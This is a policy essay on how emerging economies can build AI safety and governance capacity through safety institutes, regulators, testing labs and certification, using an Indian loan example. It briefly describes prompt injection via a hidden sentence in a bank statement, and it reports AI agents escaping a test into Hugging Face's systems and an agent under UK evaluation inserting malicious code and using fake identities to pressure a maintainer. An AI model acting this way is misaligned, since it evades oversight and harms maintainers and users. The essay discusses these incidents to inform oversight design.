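# Building National AI Safety and Governance Capacity in Emerging Economies: Institutions, Testing Labs and Skills

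## What a country needs in order to govern AI

Governments across the world are writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI), but a rule changes little by itself. If a government bans lenders from using scoring systems that are biased against some borrowers, someone in the country has to measure the bias, receive complaints and order lenders to stop. Capacity is a state's ability to do such work repeatedly with its own staff, money, equipment and legal powers. Even a good study by visiting consultants does not provide that capacity, because nobody stays to repeat it when the software changes.

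Governing AI is harder for countries that import most of it. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe these countries as dependent on systems designed for societies and economies very different from their own. The companies behind those systems answer mainly to other governments.

Much of the work is called AI assurance, which means assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy, and communicating the result, through tests, audits or certification. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a policy brief by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa. Most of them said that people in their regions rarely use the term "AI assurance" and instead speak of "responsible AI", "AI trust and safety" or "AI compliance".

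### Which countries, and what to call them

An emerging economy is a country that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) classifies among its "emerging market and developing economies" rather than its advanced economies. In the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Database* (2025), that group includes India, Kenya and Brazil, but also China, Poland, Qatar and Somalia, and the IMF says it uses no strict criteria to separate the two groups. The World Bank sorts countries more finely, by national income per person. It classifies India and Kenya as lower-middle-income and Brazil as upper-middle-income.

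Neither label measures what a state can do. Togo rose from low to lower-middle income in July 2026, and the deciding factor, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), was a census that cut the estimate of its population by 11.7%, a revision that left its ministries no better staffed.

Many writers on AI governance prefer the term "Global South". Patrick and Huggins (2023), in *The Term "Global South" Is Surging. It Should Be Retired*, trace it to the American activist Carl Oglesby in 1969 and credit its spread to the 1980 report of a commission led by the former West German chancellor Willy Brandt. They object that it lumps together some 130 countries with little in common. For example, Malaysia's income per person, adjusted for prices, was more than eight times Zambia's. Bull and Banik (2025), in *The Rebirth of the Global South*, count five senses of the term in the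 literature, including a synonym for poorer countries, a diplomatic alliance and a shared history of colonial rule.

Dias knows the objections to the term but keeps it because it groups nations that face similar development problems and because many of those nations use it for themselves. Okolo and Raji write "Global Majority" instead, but Bull and Banik point out that Russia has promoted "the global majority" as a label that suits its own position. "Emerging economy" is vague about wealth, but it is the safer term for deciding which institutions to build because it implies nothing about a country's politics or allegiances.

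### One loan, five public functions

A hypothetical Indian bank wants to lend to shopkeepers who have no credit history. It rents access from an American company to a large language model, an AI model trained on large amounts of text. The model extracts the figures from each applicant's bank statements and bills. The bank's own software adds repayment records, computes a score and refuses anyone below a cut-off.

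The bank has legitimate reasons for wanting this. A committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, listed new ways of assessing credit among the uses of AI in finance, and bias and decisions nobody can explain among the risks. In August 2026 the central bank's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, told banks that AI can approve loans that humans would have turned down, as TechRadar reported in *India central bank head says AI can approve loans*. The state therefore has to allow useful versions of these systems while catching harmful ones. This requires five functions, which different bodies usually perform.

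| Function | Body that usually performs it | What it needs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Making rules | Legislature, ministry or sector regulator | Test results and incident reports that show which harms occur and which ones anybody can measure |
| Testing | AI safety institute, private or university laboratory, the company's own validators | A rule that settles what counts as failure, and legal access to models and data |
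| Certifying | Certification body, working to a published standard | Tests that give the same result in different hands |
| Responding to incidents | Computer emergency response team (CERT) | A duty on companies to report, and testers who can reproduce the fault |
| Enforcing | Sector regulator, data protection authority, courts | A clear rule, and evidence that survives a challenge |

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, makes the rules for the loan system. It drafted its *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) in June 2026 and issued the final version on 3 December. Under the draft, a bank is accountable for the outcomes of every model it uses, whether it built the model or bought it. The final version keeps that principle, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026). Where the guidance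 conflicts with the central bank's binding directions, the directions prevail. Brazil's AI bill would go further. As Dias describes it, the bill would make risk and impact assessments mandatory and let regulators accredit professional assessors.

Ministries also have to keep such rules consistent across sectors. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary published by India's Press Information Bureau, recommends a governance group, an expert committee and a safety institute. On 13 April 2026, the electronics and IT ministry announced an AI Governance and Economic Group. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes it as India's first formal top-level body for coordinating AI policy between ministries.

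Rule-makers who do not talk to testers can make testing harder. Dias gives the example of AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya. To assess AI safety without breaching data protection law, it resorted to federated learning, in which the data never leave the devices that hold them, and to blockchain cryptography. Both are expensive and hard to run. Dias thinks removing names from the data could have protected people equally well for much less money.

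Testing starts inside the bank. The Reserve Bank of India's draft calls for a validator who is independent of the people who developed, own or use the model, and for a fairness assessment when a model might treat some customers unfairly. One way to assess fairness is to submit pairs of applications that differ only in the surname and compare their scores. This test is an evaluation in the strict sense because it measures how often a system fails or causes harm.

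An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests AI models, develops testing methods and advises the state. It would probably supply the method for testing a bank's loan software and test the American model it is built on, but it would seldom examine the software itself. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, lists three functions for such institutes: evaluation, basic research and the exchange of information. The article treats the European Union's AI Office as a different kind of body because it can demand information from model providers and impose sanctions.

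Suppose the American company then shows the bank a certificate that it meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A certification body issues the certificate after a conformity assessment, which checks that a product, process or organisation meets a stated standard. An accreditation body vouches for the certifier. But ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's policies and procedures, so a company can hold the certificate honestly even if its model misjudges Marathi-speaking shopkeepers.

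Certifying the loan system itself would require tests that any competent tester could repeat, and the field still does not have enough of them. In AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, companies that took part in a Singapore testing pilot asked for standards that would lead two testers of the same system to the same result. The central bank's draft would require banks to validate bought models themselves, whatever the seller has certified.

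The American company might update its model overnight, and approvals in two districts might collapse because the new version reads handwritten receipts differently. Or a fraudster might hide an instruction in an uploaded bank statement that makes the model report a high income, a trick known as prompt injection. The draft warns banks of both dangers. A CERT receives reports of security incidents, coordinates the response and issues warnings, so the fraud is part of its job. The collapse in approvals may not be, because nobody broke in, and the authorities will probably learn of it gradually through customer complaints. In both cases, every other bank that rents the same model is exposed, and will learn of the problem only if the first bank reports it.

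Enforcement again falls to the central bank, as supervisor. It has little direct power over a company in California, but it does have power over the bank that uses the company's model. The draft therefore asks banks to write audit rights for themselves and their supervisor into contracts with model sellers, and to keep the means to override, suspend or shut down an AI model. A government could try to regulate the foreign company directly, as the European Union does. Dias observes that the EU's rules drew tariff threats, and that most developing economies have less leverage to withstand such pressure.

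### Testing the model and testing the system

In this example, an evaluator could test either the model or the system. Singapore AISI, in *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, calls the model the "core engine" and the system the complete product around it. To test the model, an evaluator typically runs a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the result is relevant to every product that uses the model. To test the system, the evaluator applies for loans through the bank's software as a shopkeeper would and checks the decisions.

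The two tests can disagree without either being wrong. In an invented example, the model misreads the income in 2 of every 100 English documents and 8 of every 100 Marathi ones. On a benchmark in which 95% of the documents are English, it scores nearly 98%, which looks excellent. As a sensible precaution, the bank then automatically refuses any application in which the income the model reads does not match the income on the form. Every misreading now leads to a refusal, so the bank turns away honest applicants with Marathi documents four times as often as those with English ones. Testing the model alone would not have revealed these refusals, because the bank's rule issues them.

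Dias lists sources of such faults that model tests do not cover: fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), the standing instructions that a company gives the model, filters on inputs and outputs, the interface and the login. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) gives practical evidence of the same problem from a project that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other jurisdictions. Connecting a model to existing data and software created more points at which it could fail. The tolerable error rate depended on the use, and was far lower for a clinic than for a customer-service chatbot. Even so, most testing at the time focused on the safety of the underlying models.

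Dias considers system tests especially necessary in developing countries, because developers there often build on open models from elsewhere. Anybody can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and once a local company has retrained it, the original maker's test results no longer apply. For a rented model like the bank's, the case for system tests is more about control. Nobody in India can change how the American company trained the model, and few can look inside it. But the instructions, customer data, cut-off and appeals desk are all in India, where an Indian regulator can reach them, and a tester can examine their combined effect without the American company's secrets.

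Testing only finished products has limits, however. If forty banks rent the same model, checking it once for defects takes less work than having each bank check it separately. Tests of a bank's loan system would also miss some dangers, such as whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid. A country that tests only finished products will have to rely on another government or the model's developer to assess that risk. As a fallback for models that outsiders cannot inspect properly, the Reserve Bank of India draft proposes identifying the risks that follow from the missing information and restricting the model's use accordingly.

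### Why the risks differ from country to country

Testers should look for different risks in different places. Dias reports that fraud by cybercriminal groups is one of the most prevalent AI risks in Southeast Asia. In India, caste discrimination is widespread, but a well-known test for prejudice in language models, the bias benchmark for question answering (BBQ), doesn't cover it. BBQ covers nine other characteristics, from age to sexual orientation. A model could therefore pass BBQ and still give a borrower a lower rating because their surname suggests a low caste.

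The third case is the most serious. Dias links AI-enabled hate speech and disinformation to persecution and armed conflict in Myanmar, Syria, Sudan and Ethiopia. Western researchers' measures of toxic language may miss the coded words people use in such incitement.

Dangers such as fraud and prejudice exist in every region, but they vary in how common they are, what form they take and how much damage they do before anybody stops them. Dias argues that marginalised communities in developing countries often suffer more from the same fault, because fewer people understand the technology and less money goes into prevention and redress. Governments also rank the risks differently. Okolo and Raji note that the African Union's 2024 strategy puts environmental harm among its four main categories, and they connect this to the continent's experience of pollution from mining and oil. Continent-wide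 summaries are too coarse to plan from, and Dias recommends that each country begin with its own risk assessment.

The harm a country most wants to address affects which institution looks most urgent. Countering scams requires fast warnings, while reducing caste bias in lending requires a regulator with power over lenders and patient work on tests. Recognizing coded incitement requires people who know the language and the conflict, many of whom work outside government.

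### Five views of what to build first

Few emerging economies can build all five functions at once, and there are five main views on where to start:

- Found a dedicated AI safety institute, so that the state has technical experts of its own to inform everything else it does.
- Strengthen the regulators and standards bodies that already exist, because they have legal powers and know the sectors where companies put AI to use.
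- Begin with incident response, because reports of real failures show a government where the harm is and let it act quickly.
- Share laboratories, staff and tests between countries, because many states are too small or too poor to maintain a full set alone.
- Put adoption and computing power first, because a country that neither uses nor builds much AI will have few people able to govern it.

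## The case for a dedicated AI safety institute

A government that cannot measure the risks of an AI model has to accept somebody else's measurements, usually the developer's or a foreign state's. Advocates of starting with an AI safety institute think this dependence is the first problem to solve. *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, an October 2026 opinion article in the Hindustan Times, warned that other countries would otherwise decide what AI safety means for the developing world, and that India would "inherit their answers".

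Rich countries have the same worry. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper from Germany's digital industry association, said that the federal government lacked a detailed enough picture of what frontier models (the most capable at a given time) can do.

Advocates also point to the shortage of experts. Chaudhuri (2024), in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, an essay for the think tank Carnegie India, reports that Indian supporters think the government may lack the skills to test AI systems. An engineer who can test a language model for a bank can do much the same for a hospital, so one team could serve several regulators. If the central bank, the health ministry and the election commission each hired two testers, none would have enough people to run a laboratory.

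Ravindran and Joshi (2026), in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, similarly argue that India has drawn up thoughtful guidelines but still lacks people "whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect". They wrote after hundreds of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test at a leading AI company and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open AI research. By their account, the company needed about two months and Hugging Face's own disclosure to fully understand what had happened. The incident is good evidence that developers cannot always measure their own systems, but weaker evidence for an institute in India, because the agents escaped inside an American company where no Indian tester would have been present.

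### A voice abroad

The other main argument is diplomatic. Dias cites a 2024 survey by a United Nations advisory body, which found that 118 countries, most of them developing, belonged to none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, argued that an institute would keep India involved in the international AI safety discussions it had already joined. Chaudhuri's supporters hoped India would go further, acting as a bridge between rich and poor countries and inspiring others to follow, so that rich countries would not write the global norms alone.

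So far, having a dedicated institute does not seem to be enough to secure a seat in the international network of AI safety institutes. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and NIST, the American standards agency, listed Kenya among the ten initial members. Dias counts Kenya as the network's only developing country, even though India and China each have a dedicated institute or agency. *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, warns that collaboration demands staff time, capacity and possibly money, which a small institute would have to take from its testing.

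In *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, written for the youth organisation Encode before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Podar, Baffour and colleagues asked rich governments to help the Global South set up AI safety institutes. They called for a study within six months of the obstacles to such institutes, with plans for implementation within two years, supported by partnerships and fellowships. They argue mainly that helping is in rich countries' own interest, because weak oversight of AI in one country could harm others. They compare this risk to what happened in 2008, when Chinese producers sold milk and infant formula contaminated with melamine, which harmed more than 300,000 children and led 24 countries to impose bans.

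*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes a single institute for the whole continent, which would test locally developed models and study the region's own risks. However, if foreign governments fund the institute and train its staff, they may also influence what it measures, which is the kind of dependence the institute is supposed to reduce.

Chaudhuri also met many sceptics in Indian industry and government. They feared another bureaucracy in a field where several ministries already have their own views on regulation, and some asked whether India was considering an institute only because the West wanted it to. Chaudhuri attributes much of this scepticism to a belief that safety institutes are essentially rule-making bodies, which the first institutes were not.

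### What the first institutes did

The British government set up a taskforce on advanced models in April 2023 and turned it into an AI safety institute that November, when it hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found that all three were technical government bodies that concentrated on the safety of advanced models and had no regulatory powers. Their work had four main parts:

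- **Testing.** The UK institute checked whether models could help with cyberattacks, supply expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, or act on their own in ways that humans would struggle to control. It also tried to get past the models' safeguards.
- **Research on methods.** British researchers explored "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. The institute also released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use.
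- **Advice.** The US institute drafted guidelines to help developers keep powerful models from misuse and theft.
- **Exchange with peers.** Institutes signed agreements to share methods and information, mostly with one another.

A country doesn't have to do all of this. Araujo and colleagues place the UK and US "upstream", where researchers invent tests, and Japan "downstream". Japan's institute planned to use its partners' evaluations and announced that it would do no research and development. This model is cheaper for an emerging economy, but it meets only half of the advocates' aim, because the country would produce its own results while foreigners still decided what to test for.

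None of the three institutes could compel a company to do anything. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, notes that the British institute can find a dangerous capability but cannot necessarily make the company strengthen its safeguards, delay a release or submit the model for more tests. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that Britain had passed no law requiring such evaluations by early 2026.

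Some Indians who want more AI testing want more than an institute. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Srinivas Padmanabhuni, an AI testing specialist and chief technology officer of AiEnsured, calls for an independent regulator that could demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay releases. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, would keep rules for models voluntary until an Indian laboratory trains a frontier model, but would make rules binding for companies that use AI for decisions such as hiring and credit. Both still want India to be able to test AI systems independently.

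### Inside a ministry or at arm's length

The first three institutes were all part of government: Britain's was in its science and technology ministry, America's in NIST and Japan's in an agency under the economy ministry. Araujo and colleagues think being in government helped the institutes obtain models, because companies that refused to cooperate risked stricter rules later. It may also have let them see sensitive information that other agencies would not have shared with outsiders.

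The drawback is that a new government can redirect an institute's work. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* counts two shifts in its mandate in 15 months. In June 2025, the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose mission gives more weight to national security and competitiveness. Wählisch accepts that ministers should set priorities for a public body, but wants it to have stable funding and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings, so that its results do not change with the government.

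A government can convert an existing body instead of founding a new one. Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 brief from a European think tank, compared how fast the two kinds started. Within 81 days of getting its leadership, the UK's new institute had published a progress report and hired researchers with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies. The EU's AI Office, which grew out of existing EU structures, still had no chief scientist and no head for its safety unit 104 days after its launch. But Singapore also adapted an existing body, at a university, and had already tested a frontier model. A converted body can therefore start quickly too, and the UK institute also had generous funding and strong support from the then prime minister.

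### A central laboratory or a hub

Chaudhuri proposed a looser arrangement for India, which "does not even need to be called an institute". It would have a physical base at a leading technology university or a centre for social-impact projects, with links to groups working on AI elsewhere. Technologists from Kenya and Nauru could work there alongside Germans and Americans, using cheap computing power to adapt open models to problems in farming, water and health. Existing ministries would continue to make the rules.

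A hub suits a country with many languages, since no single laboratory could employ specialists in all of them. But it weakens the argument about scarce experts, because people spread over ten campuses cannot easily work as one team. It also complicates access to confidential models. Companies want to protect trade secrets and deal with few separate procedures, so they would probably refuse to negotiate with each campus. A workable compromise might be a small central team that holds the agreements with companies and runs the confidential tests, while universities write and check the questions in local languages. Chaudhuri's version also focuses so much on innovation that safety testing could become a minor activity.

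### Security alone or social harms too

Germany's National Security Council, chaired by the chancellor, decided on 8 June 2026 to create an AI safety institute. The decision carries out a commitment that Germany made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). The institute will analyse the capabilities and risks of advanced models, cooperate with similar bodies abroad and develop common standards, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI Safety Institute*. Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) describes it as a joint creation of the digital and interior ministries.

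German groups disagree about how much else the institute should cover. Bitkom wants it to concentrate on threats from frontier models to national security and technological sovereignty, and to stay out of regulation. Kira's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a lobbying entry from a German centre that studies AI risks, likewise calls for an independent scientific body that is not a regulator. According to Wählisch, researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want a much wider remit. The institute would also examine whether AI respects privacy and ethical norms, whether people supervise it properly, and how employers, hospitals, government offices and the police use it.

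A safety institute with a narrow remit would leave fewer gaps in Germany than in India or Kenya. If Germany's institute ignores biased hiring software, the EU's AI law and several German authorities still cover some of the problem. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026), which criticises safety institutes for neglecting systems already in use, points out that most developing countries lack these additional layers of scrutiny.

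A new institute also has a practical reason not to copy the British agenda. Araujo and colleagues expect diminishing returns as more countries run the same general tests on the same models, and suggest that each institute specialise. Another general test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks adds little if the British have already run a good one, but tests of whether the model misunderstands regional accents or treats people differently by caste may not exist elsewhere. Padmanabhuni lists both among the things tests in India should cover.

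A wide mandate is also risky because a small staff that has to cover everything from bioweapons to school software will do most of it badly. An emerging economy would do better to choose a few harms, including social ones, that matter at home and that foreign institutes do not measure. *India's AI Safety Institute*, published by Tech Policy Press when India was planning its institute, similarly recommended that India take part in the global debate while promoting safety measures suited to emerging economies and attending to its own needs.

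### What happens when staff find a serious risk

Wählisch thinks this question matters far more than which of the several interested cities hosts the German institute. The government still had to decide which authority could demand a correction, when to involve the national cybersecurity office, the telecommunications regulator or the European AI Office, and when to tell the public. Without a formal process for turning findings into decisions, the institute could produce impressive research that has no effect.

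The Indian bank from the loan example shows what such a route would need. Suppose an institute tested the American model behind the bank's software and found that one hidden sentence in a document reliably made it overstate an applicant's income. The institute could tell the company and hope for a repair. The Reserve Bank of India could do more, because it supervises every bank in India that rents the model. But it would have to know about the problem, so the institute would need a duty to report serious findings to it. The institute's agreement with the company would also have to let it share confidential findings with the regulator. Both are much easier to settle before the first test than during a dispute.

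Testing can also cause incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that the UK institute was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. To its credit, its staff detected the behaviour, disclosed it and set out to change their methods. Wählisch wants Germany to have strict limits on outside access, continuous monitoring and independent review of serious incidents. A new institute with a handful of staff should probably not run such tests until it can meet those conditions.

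### How much money institutes have

Dias reports that India initially allocated about 2 million US dollars to AI "trust and safety", and Brazil about 7 million. She compares these amounts with much larger sums for institutes in rich countries in 2025. The earlier figures from the Centre for Future Generations suggest that some of those larger sums are not annual budgets.

| Country or bloc | Dias, in US dollars | Centre for Future Generations (2024) | How the figures fit together |
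|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 82 million | 10 million dollars for 2024/25 | They conflict, and the gap is eightfold |
| United Kingdom | 65 million | Over £100 million at first, with yearly funding to 2030 | They probably cover different periods |
| European Union | 51 million | €46.5 million to set up the AI Office | Apparently the same sum, converted |
| Canada | 36.5 million | 50 million Canadian dollars over five years | Apparently the same sum, so about 7 million US dollars a year |
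| Brazil | 7 million | None given | An initial allocation, not an institute's yearly budget |
| India | 2 million | None given | An initial allocation, not an institute's yearly budget |

Galdon Clavell and Magaard give very different figures for the new institutes, with an average budget of 10 million dollars and a few dozen staff each. Their budget figure is the most recent, from July 2026, but they don't give a source or say which year it covers.

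These figures cannot all be right. Dias's four figures for rich countries average almost 59 million dollars. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count eleven members in the international network, so an average of 10 million implies a total of 110 million. On Dias's figures, the US and UK alone had 147 million in 2025, which would put the average above 13 million even if the other nine members had spent nothing. An average of 10 million is plausible only if we use the older US figure of 10 million and spread both Canada's money and the EU's one-off set-up money over five years. The US, UK, Canada and EU would then have about 92 million a year between them, leaving some 18 million for the other seven members. The 10 million average is best treated as a rough guide to what a typical institute spends in a year, and the British budget as an exception.

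On that reading, India's 2 million dollars is a fifth of a typical yearly budget, whereas a comparison with Britain or America suggests a thirtieth or a fortieth. The money also pays for more staff in Delhi than it would in London, but it doesn't buy more access to an American model.

India and Brazil could both afford to spend more. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put India's national AI mission at roughly $1.25 billion and Brazil's AI plan at about $4.25 billion. The allocations that Dias reports equal about one dollar in every 600 of those totals. Ten million dollars would be 0.8% of India's mission, although an institute would need that amount every year.

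### Dependence on the companies

An institute that needs a company's permission to test its models has a reason to go easy on that company. Wählisch argues that an institute may lose access to the next model if it criticises too forcefully. A company can also mention government testing in its own reports without revealing what the testers found or whether they considered the company's response adequate. Araujo and colleagues also worry that a comfortable voluntary arrangement may make a government less inclined to pursue effective regulation.

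Mohanty and Bharadwaj's case for an Indian institute lends this worry some support. They expected the private sector to back the idea, partly because national testing capacity "could help counteract burdensome regulation". That may be harmless, since officials who understand a risk can write a narrower rule. But companies that support an institute hoping to avoid a law will not want it to publish evidence that the law is needed.

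Araujo and colleagues reply that an institute without regulatory powers is better placed to work with companies, provided it is open about what it does and leaves enforcement to other agencies. They also think that a public body is better protected from capture than one run by industry. Their case for separating testing from enforcement is reasonable, but it assumes that an enforcer exists and will act on the testers' findings. It also works better for large markets, because the threat of regulation that may have helped London and Washington obtain models carries less weight coming from a small country. India and Brazil have more leverage than most because, according to Dias, they have the second and third largest shares of visitors to ChatGPT, after the United States.

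An emerging economy can reduce its dependence on foreign AI companies by choosing what it tests. Its institute can examine open-weight models without the developer's permission, and a local regulator can require banks and hospitals to open their finished systems to testing. An institute that starts with these needs foreign companies only for early or deep access to closed models. It can also announce in advance that it will publish its results and name any company that refuses to cooperate, so that publishing a bad result does not look like a hostile act.

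Another answer is to give the testers legal powers of their own. Araujo and colleagues see advantages in this, because rules written alongside technical experts might be sounder. The EU's AI Office works this way, and the Centre for Future Generations doubted that the office could earn companies' trust while also enforcing the law against them. But in a country with very few experts, separating testers from enforcers may leave each body with too few people to do its job.

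## The case for building on regulators and standards bodies

A bank, a welfare office, a hospital or a police force can do serious harm with software that no safety institute would consider dangerous. People who want to build on existing bodies argue that most of the harm from AI today comes from such systems, and that authorities with legal power over them already exist. A central bank can restrict a lender, and a court can stop the police from using facial recognition. A new institute would need years, and probably a new law, to acquire similar powers. Supporters would therefore spend first on testers for existing regulators, and on the standards bodies and certifiers that help regulators decide which tests to trust.

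### What auditors found in systems already in use

Much of the evidence comes from Galdon Clavell and Magaard, whose organisation, Eticas, audits AI systems. They searched for independent audits and assessments of AI systems used in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, and found fewer than 20 published in ten years. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone, but often cannot find out which agency runs them or whether they are still in use.

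Eticas earns money from audits, so it has an interest in finding a shortage, and a count of published audits misses unpublished ones. Neither point matters much, because even five times as many audits, all of them in Latin America, would cover fewer than half of the 234 algorithms.

In 2019 and 2020 Eticas examined a system in one Latin American country that scores 3.9 million children, using 280 variables, and alerts local offices to the 5% it rates most at risk. The model predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that separates children from their families, an outcome chosen from five candidates because the model could predict it best. Officials presented the score as a child's risk of having their rights violated. But many children suffer severe abuse without ever entering such a programme, and the score identifies them poorly.

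The system's reported performance was also misleading. Its headline figure was 0.94, which is roughly the chance that the model ranks a child who was later separated above one who was not. But only about 3 in every 1,000 children are separated, and the model flagged 73% of them at the threshold that triggers an alert. Among 100,000 children, it would raise 5,000 alerts. About 220 of these, or one in 23, would concern a child whom the authorities later separate, and the system would miss another 80 such children. The remaining alerts are not all mistakes, since a child can be in danger without the state stepping in, but a caseworker who had heard only the figure of 0.94 would expect a far higher share of alerts to be followed by a separation.

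The developers had left out indigenous status, presumably to prevent discrimination, yet indigenous children still received higher scores. They had also left 16- and 17-year-olds out of the training data, but the system scored them every month. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never published it.

The Inter-American Development Bank published the audit it commissioned of Robot Laura, a system that predicts which patients will deteriorate and had processed 8.6 million patient visits in Brazil by 2021. The auditors compared its predictions with patient outcomes in 2,874 records from one hospital. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 68% of the men it flagged died in hospital, compared with 39% of the women, so its alerts for women were more often false. It also failed to flag an unusually large share of the women in that age group who died. The auditors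 recommended telling hospital staff about the weakness and adjusting the alert threshold.

None of these findings required confidential information from a frontier AI company. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that small teams did the work on modest budgets, and that the institutions using the systems had often never run the relevant analyses.

### Why legal power matters more than a new institute

Galdon Clavell and Magaard also argue that the recently created safety institutes will not close this gap. They say the institutes in the international network watch frontier models, and that none has a mandate to monitor systems after release, measure the effects on people those systems score, or hold anyone to account for harm that has already happened. This is slightly too sweeping, because Singapore's institute has published advice on testing finished systems, although no welfare ministry is required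 to give the institute access.

Two cases in the paper show the difference legal power makes. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, software that the Indian state of Telangana uses to link people's records across databases. The state refused access, and Amnesty could publish only its method and its findings on human rights. In Buenos Aires, campaign groups went to court over the city's facial recognition system, which the police could lawfully use only to look for listed fugitives. Court-ordered technical examinations revealed searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list, and the court declared the system unconstitutional. An institute that relies on voluntary cooperation would often be refused access, as Amnesty was.

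Legal power is less useful when the government would have to investigate itself. The ministry responsible for social policy was the client for the child-welfare audit, and it had little reason to publicise the results. A court, a data protection authority or a national audit office is a better overseer of state-run software than the ministry in charge of the service.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not expect regulators to move first, however. They look to the dozen or so development agencies and foundations that provide most of the 350 to 600 million dollars a year for AI in international development. To their knowledge, none of these funders makes independent evaluation a binding condition of funding. A funder could add that condition to its next contract, while a legislature might take years to require the same. This approach suits a donor-funded crop forecast or health chatbot, but it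 would not cover the Indian bank's loan software, which a private lender funds. Funders can also suppress bad results. An international institution had both financed the child-welfare system and prompted its audit, so Galdon Clavell and Magaard want contracts to guarantee, before the results are known, that evaluations will be published.

### From an international committee to a certificate

A regulator that orders a test needs a reason to trust the tester. Most industries provide one through a chain of standards and checks, and AI is starting to develop its own. For example, an Indian company that sells the bank its loan-scoring software might want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

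1. An international committee writes the standard. For AI this is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, usually shortened to SC 42, which belongs to two global standards organisations, ISO and the IEC. Countries' standards bodies send experts to draft the text and then vote on it. Publication requires the approval of at least three-quarters of those voting.
2. A national standards body adopts it. In India this is the Bureau of Indian Standards. Adoption gives regulators and public buyers a domestic text to refer to, but following it remains voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.
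3. A certification body checks the company. Its auditors first read the documents, then visit to see whether staff follow them. If the company passes, they return at least once a year and repeat the full audit every three years. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the rules for all certifiers of management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for those that handle AI, such as what their auditors must know about it.
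4. An accreditation body checks the certifier, including how it trains auditors and avoids conflicts of interest. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 17011, governs accreditation bodies.
5. Mutual recognition lets the certificate count abroad. Accreditation bodies review one another, and those that pass agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent. A buyer in Germany can then accept the Indian company's certificate without a second audit.

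This example does not need a testing laboratory, because ISO/IEC 42001 does not require independent testing of the software. Laboratories have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17025, which covers matters such as staff competence, the validity of methods and the reporting of uncertainty. A laboratory could seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 to test loan software for bias, but the accreditation body would first need a defined method to judge the laboratory against.

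ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as designed to align with ISO/IEC 27001, the widely used information security standard. This alignment makes the chain cheaper to build in a country with a large software industry, because local certifiers who audit information security already know the format, though they still have to learn about AI.

### What the certificate proves

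An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence about an organisation. It covers only the part of the business named on it, so a buyer should first check whether that part includes the product.

| Question about the loan software | What a certificate tells the regulator |
|---|---|
| Is somebody responsible for AI risks? | Yes, within the part of the business it covers |
| Has the company assessed how the software could harm applicants? | Yes, but not whether the assessment was right |
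| Does the company look for faults and correct them? | It has a procedure, and auditors checked a sample of the records |
| How often does the software misread documents in Marathi? | Nothing |
| Is the American model underneath it reliable? | Only that the company has a process for managing suppliers |
| Does the software comply with the law? | Nothing definite |

A company could measure how much more often its software misreads Marathi documents than English ones, record the figure, have a manager accept it, and still pass the audit.

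Galdon Clavell and Magaard call the standard a low bar for this reason. Dias is more favourable and suggests that countries that struggle to test AI directly could begin with organisational practices, using ISO/IEC 42001 as a ready-made reference. These positions are compatible. A certified company at least keeps records that an inspector can demand, and has a named person who must answer questions about them. But a regulator short of staff may accept the certificate in place of a test.

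Standards for the tests themselves will take longer, so a regulator that needs a bias test for lenders next year will have to write its own. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists a new series on testing AI systems. The committee expected to work on a standard for systems that stop learning after release within about three years, and on one for systems that keep learning in five years or more. It has also set up joint groups on AI certification schemes and on AI in finance.

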